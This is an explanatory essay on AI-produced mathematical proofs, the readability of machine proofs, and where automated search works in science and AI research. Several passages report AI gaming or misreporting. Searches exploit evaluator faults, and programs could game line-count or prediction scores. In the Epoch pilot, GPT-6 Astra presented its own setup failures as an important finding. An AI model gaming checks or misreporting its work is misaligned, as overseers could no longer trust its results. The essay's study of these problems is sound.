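"At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works with Lean (quoted in McBurnett). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects other early reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

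People began explaining the proof at once. The hypothesis is strictly a claim about the zeta function, which is built from the whole numbers and is zero at certain points. The positions of these zeros determine how far the primes stray from the estimate, and the hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps:

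1. Results from many parts of number theory give an upper bound on certain sums over the primes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would make these sums exceed the bound, so there is none.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods, and almost all the difficulty is in the first. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the proof. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the main bound to thirteen further hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them. A reader can therefore follow how the bound leads to the theorem but still has to trust Lean for most of the bound's proof.

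Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for other number systems, assuming three published theorems. Applying an idea to a new case is normally good evidence of understanding it. Here it is weaker evidence that people understand the method, because McBurnett says AI did much of the searching, drafting and formalising in all of these projects.

On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". But its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) also says that "rigorous human understanding" is still to come, after an arduous journey. The institute says the principles behind its prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

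### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede think that proofs must be intelligible and shareable to serve their purpose. They argue that proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a mathematician can check every step alone, but only if the author can communicate the steps and the mathematician can understand them.

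Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, yet they convince people. The usual explanation is that mathematicians could expand a good proof into a complete formal one. On this view, the formal proof is the ideal and the readable one is a convenient sketch of it. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

The Riemann proof, for example, is 17 million lines long. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to finish it. In practice, anyone who believes the theorem because of this proof is trusting software.

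However, they can run a checker themselves, as dozens of people did, instead of taking another person's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians routinely trust colleagues about results outside their own field, so the two kinds of proof differ only in how much trust they require. Their stronger argument is that a readable proof passes on ideas, while running a checker does not.

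DeMillo and Lipton go further and say that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all". In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process in which people read, criticise, generalise and use the proof. This process cannot begin if nobody can read the proof.

The opposing view is that a checked derivation settles the question and exposition can follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities come close to this view. They declared "full confidence" in the proof and wrote that they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. They are right that the theorem is true. Referees often miss errors in long papers, and hardly any published proof has been checked as thoroughly as this one.

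Whether exposition will follow a proof depends on the theorem. The Riemann hypothesis had an atlas and a long guide within days, but it is the most famous problem in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts, which by DeMillo and Lipton's count contained claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Few of those problems are likely to attract ninety volunteers. Tao warns of "proof indigestion", where proofs arrive faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. He would give more credit for explaining and refereeing. Weinreich doubts that this will be enough, because checking large numbers of AI-written papers sounds boring and because mathematicians understand an argument best when they have written it up themselves.

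Tao's rule is that authors should not publish a result until they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. The rule would keep many poorly understood proofs out of journals. But if it also applied to posting code online, it would have kept the Riemann proof from the people now working out what it means.

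Much of this disagreement is about the word "proof". Both sides can accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that, in early December 2026, nobody could fully explain why. They differ about how much credit the derivation deserves before somebody can fully explain why the hypothesis is true, and about who should explain it.

### Does a shorter proof explain more?

A program can score a proof's length by counting its lines and rejecting any version that the checker does not accept. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, soon produced a much shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett puts this proof at about 300,000 lines, while the 25 November version that Rubinstein checked has 76,000. At ten seconds a line, that version takes less than a month to read.

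Shortening a proof can clearly help, because nobody learns much from studying unnecessary steps. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge bet most of the original would turn out to be unnecessary. The shorter version also restores some of what De Toffoli and Duede value, since one person could at least read it all.

The shortest proof need not be the one that explains most. Take the formula 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. One proof checks that the formula holds for n = 1, and then that adding n + 1 to n(n + 1)/2 gives the formula for n + 1. This proof is short and a checker will accept it, but you have to know the formula before you can use it. Another proof derives the formula by writing the numbers from 1 to n in a row, and then again underneath in reverse order. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two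 rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row adds up to half of that.

The proof with two rows shows where the formula comes from. It also works for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, where four columns of 18 make 72, so the sum is half of that, 36. If we compare proofs only by their number of lines, we have no reason to prefer this one.

A more striking case is the Jacobian conjecture, which held that if a map given by polynomials can be reversed near every point, and meets certain other conditions, then it can be reversed as a whole. In 2026 Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. Weinreich points out that it is easy to verify by hand but much harder to see where it came from. Shortening the counterexample would not help, because it is already very short. Tao published an explanation of it, based partly on ideas he got from AI.

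Line counts are also easy to reduce without simplifying the proof. A single line of Lean can call a procedure that fills in many steps, and anyone can shorten a proof by moving some of its lemmas into a library. A program rewarded only for writing proofs with few lines would probably do both, and the result could be harder to read than the original.

### Which stages could have an objective

Each stage in Tao's final version suggests something that a program or a person could measure:

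| Stage | Possible score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | Number of listed problems solved | Whether the problems were worth solving |
| Verifying it | The checker's verdict | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Explaining it | Readers' improvement on new questions | Readers and questions that were not in the test |
| Acceptance | Citations and later use | Why people cited or used the result |
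| Canonicalization | How much later mathematics builds on it | Results whose importance nobody has noticed yet |

Automated searches can already use the scores for finding and verifying proofs, as long as people supply the list of problems. Otherwise, a search could keep raising its score indefinitely by proving trivial theorems.

Explanation could have an objective of the kind Barman and colleagues propose, with readers tested before and after reading. Tao's requirement of an expert-level talk also tests a person instead of a text. Weinreich similarly proposes that journals should recognise people as co-owners of a work if they demonstrate an author's level of understanding of it. Such tests are slow, and Weinreich notes that explaining one paper in full detail to a sceptical audience can take an entire graduate course.

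The scores for acceptance and canonicalization are little help in guiding a search, because they arrive years or decades after the proof. A program could try to predict them, but it would be optimising a prediction of what mathematicians will value, and could exploit errors in that prediction. Tao thinks automatic filters could save referees some work, for example by flagging papers with missing references, but cannot replace the referees' judgement.

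All five stages also require that somebody already has a claim to prove. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, asks where such claims and their concepts come from. In 1936 Alan Turing defined a mathematical object, now called a Turing machine, based on the work of a human clerk following written rules. Mathematicians can judge that definition by how many good theorems followed from it, and Gangloff accepts that a program could propose formal definitions and score them the same way. But the program would first need information about what kind of thing to define. AlphaEvolve gets that information from its problem statement, whereas Turing had to notice that a clerk's routine could be studied mathematically.

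## Which research tasks automated search does well

Turing had to notice that a clerk's routine was worth defining, but most successful automated searches begin after people have made that kind of choice. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told the Academy of Achievement that his company's systems are "optimization programs". People give the program a goal, such as winning a game or making a drug effective, and it finds its own path through the possibilities. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he listed three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI:

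- a massive candidate space
- a clear objective function
- plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both

Go is well suited to automated search. It has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, every game has a winner, and a computer can simulate the rules exactly. A program can therefore produce as many games as it needs by playing itself.

### How AlphaFold met the conditions

Proteins are a harder case, because nobody has a fast and exact simulator of folding. Hassabis cites an estimate that a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. A computer that checked a trillion shapes a second would need 10²⁸⁸ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. But real proteins fold within milliseconds, so something about the energies of the different shapes must guide them. Newell and Simon thought any intelligent search needs this kind of pattern.

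In protein structure prediction, the objective is to locate a protein's atoms, and the error is the distance between their predicted and measured positions. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has tested programs every two years on proteins whose measured shapes the entrants have not seen. Predictions had to be accurate to about the width of an atom to be useful to experimenters, and AlphaFold2 reached that accuracy in 2020.

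The data came from other scientists. Measuring one protein's shape can take years, but after decades of work a public database held about 170,000 shapes. DeepMind also built knowledge of physics and evolution into the program.

AlphaFold2's developers used the objective during training, adjusting the program's internal numbers until its predictions matched known shapes. The program does not try out shapes for a new protein and score each one. A new protein has no measured shape to compare with the prediction, so users also need to know how far to trust it. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* attributes AlphaFold's success partly to its reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which would have been impossible if each one had needed an experiment.

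### A language model inside the search

FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, needs only a problem whose solutions a computer can score, not a database of solved examples. One such problem concerns points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, they are all the same or all different. The task is to choose as many points as possible without including a line. In two dimensions, the maximum is four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions, there are 6,561 points to choose from, and far too many combinations to check.

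FunSearch looks for a program that produces a good set of points, instead of looking for the set directly. The program gives every point a priority. A fixed procedure then goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The score is the number of points in the final set. The search repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a few high-scoring programs from its store and shows them to a language model.
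2. The language model writes a new program based on them.
3. The evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it fails, and otherwise scores it.
4. The system adds the new program to the store, where a high score makes it more likely to be the basis for later ones.

FunSearch stores its programs in separate groups that develop independently. It periodically clears the worst groups and restarts them with good programs from the others, so the whole search is less likely to get stuck at one local optimum. On the cap set problem in eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

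AlphaEvolve uses the same loop on a larger scale. FunSearch rewrote one short function and typically needed millions of attempts, while AlphaEvolve can edit programs hundreds of lines long and often needs only thousands of attempts. It can also spend hours evaluating a single candidate.

The language model mainly contributes by proposing sensible changes. Lenat's AM worked because small random edits to short Lisp programs often produced meaningful mathematics, but the same kind of edit ruined longer programs. A language model has learned from a lot of human code which changes are likely to make sense. Many of the candidates are therefore worth running, so the evaluator can be fairly strict. The evaluator must still be sound, because these searches also find and exploit its faults.

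### Proteins tested in a laboratory

A mathematical evaluator can check thousands of candidates with little computation. Biologists often have an equally clear test but can only afford to run it a few hundred times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports such a case. Biologists usually design new proteins with specialised models, but OpenAI used its general-purpose GPT-6 models, which worked by reasoning and writing code.

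In the first laboratory round, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. For one target, it proposed how the small protein and its target might fit together, then wrote code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which designs to test. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 tested designs (about 11 per cent) bound to their targets, with at least one success for every target.

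Eleven per cent is a useful rate when the test is reliable. If each design independently has an 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds. However, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a rate of 19 per cent. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't show precisely how far GPT-6.2 is behind. The specialised models also helped with the successful designs, so the 11 per cent is the whole system's rate, not GPT-6.2's alone.

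The second round had much higher success rates, but the task was easier because the models started from proteins that already worked. The models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, and 128 of 182 new sequences bound. For fragments of five antibodies already used as treatments, 179 of 272 redesigned versions still bound. Binding is only one of the properties that a drug needs.

### Ten problems with a score

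AI research has many tasks with a fast, automatic evaluator. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each behaviour already had public benchmarks, which are standard tests with a scoring rule.

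Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a way to retrain the small model, trained it for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If training raises a model's benchmark score from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these fractions. With two benchmarks, closing half the gap on one and a fifth on the other gives √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.32. The mean is 0 if any fraction is 0, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one benchmark. The researchers disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

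For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This is impressive for the search as a whole, but it doesn't show that the agents have better ideas. The researchers submitted their proposals without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it too high on average, as Chen and colleagues point out.

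In a separate comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a human proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so on these tasks people contributed mainly by choosing the behaviours and building the tests.

### When experts are the evaluator

Choosing which research to do has no such test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether AI models can tell good AI safety research proposals from worse ones. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the answer key had to come from experienced researchers' opinions.

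These researchers scored model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Their estimated agreement before discussion was only 53 per cent, so Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the answer key on an estimated 77 per cent of them, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60 per cent.

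Fable 5's score of 60 per cent means about 55 matches in 92 pairs. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, and a lucky score is more likely when picking the best of several models, as Fable 5 was. It is therefore unclear whether any model did better than chance, although Fable 5 probably did worse than the researchers. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

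A model could also disagree with the experts and be right. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, has a similar problem. It compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computer science with the research that human communities went on to do. The proposals matched the communities' choices poorly, but a brilliant idea that everybody else had missed would also score poorly for resemblance.

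Experts reviewed proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that most of them were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The models were better at finding the general directions that researchers pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches, which is a more specific weakness than a general lack of taste.

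### When a clear score is not enough

Some tasks with a clear score are still hard for AI agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new way of training language models. The score to beat came from a method that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen.

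One agent failed to improve on the starting method. The other achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gains on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15 per cent, and even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results.

This result is compatible with the success of Chen's agents because the comparisons were different. Chen's agents started with small models that had plenty of room for improvement, and competed with proposals that researchers had written in a day and never tested. Epoch's agents started from a strong method and competed with a finished, successful piece of research. An agent with a clear objective can measure its progress, but it still needs a good next idea. Newer models that had probably seen the human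 method during training also failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too.

Epoch has also tested models on its own everyday work and graded the results by hand. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A score that counted completed experiments would not have reflected this mistake.

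*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last weakness matters for automated search because a model that cannot recognise the better of two results will evaluate its own poorly.

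### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

If AI works best where data and scores are plentiful, scientists who use it may gather around those problems. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect across 41.3 million natural science papers, using a language model to identify those that used AI. Measured against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. F1 combines the share of AI papers the model found with the share of its identifications that were correct.

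Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.8 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a range of topics about 4.6 per cent smaller, measured by representing each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects are close together. Follow-on engagement, a measure of how often later papers building on the same work cite each other, was also 22 per cent lower.

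These are associations, since nobody randomly assigned scientists to use AI. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may adopt new tools sooner and would have published more anyway. Selection could also explain the narrower range. If AI methods only work on topics with large datasets, papers that use them will cluster there even if no scientist changed topic because of AI.

The study also does not show that science as a whole has narrowed. The total range of topics can shrink only if AI papers replace work on other topics, rather than adding to what scientists would have written anyway. The study gives a reason to look for such replacement, particularly since the career advantages would encourage it, but a difference of 4.6 per cent between two groups of papers does not measure it.

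Chen's agents show that a search can narrow even without career pressure. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that already dominated the literature. Scores kept rising as the methods became slightly less varied, so the objective gave the agents no reason to try other approaches. When Chen and colleagues required the agents to submit only ideas that another model judged novel enough, the scores were as good or better. In a separate test of conversational behaviour, the more novel method did much better for one problem and worse for another. People can therefore ask for variety, but they have to decide that it matters.

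### Which choices are left to people?

*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI agents run the whole research cycle. An agent would choose actions to maximise expected information gain about a changing set of hypotheses, giving later gains less weight. People would set the broad direction and check the results. In a further stage, agents would invent new scientific frameworks and maximise Φ, the power and scope of the questions that a framework makes possible. Naming this quantity Φ does not provide a way to compute it, so someone would still have to judge which questions are powerful.

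People currently make such judgements even in highly automated projects. DeepMind chose to predict the final shapes of proteins. Chen and colleagues chose ten behaviours that researchers already knew how to test, and they warn that new kinds of failure may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise. People also have to decide when a result is good enough to rely on. Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude that search is most useful for science when it has well-defined objectives, rigorous checks and human judgement.

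AI might still come to make these choices well. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap in judging proposals, and Fable 5 already agreed with the experts on 69 per cent of the pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Progress has been fast on scored tasks. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training program run faster with the help of one of two models. Those with the newer model got as far in 4.4 hours of work as the others did in eight.

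The difference between scored and judged tasks may come partly from training. Developers improve models at mathematics and coding by rewarding good answers, which is much easier when a computer can check them. If training is part of the cause, better ways to score judgement should lead to better judgement. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewers' ratings of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, a much larger set than TASTE, but these ratings are still opinions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test scored against experimental results instead. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked models how likely each experiment was to support its hypothesis. A model can therefore score well even if most experts would have disagreed with it.

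Hassabis goes further and conjectures that an ordinary computer can efficiently learn "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". If he is right, there may be no limit in principle to how well AI can predict which experiments will work. Scientists' preferences are patterns too, so AI could learn to predict which projects they would choose.

A prediction of what scientists would choose is not a reason to choose it. Suppose a model could predict exactly how likely each of two projects was to succeed, where one would help a few patients with a fatal disease and the other would help millions with a mild one. Two people could accept all its predictions and still disagree about which project to fund. Neither more accurate predictions nor a faster search would settle that disagreement.
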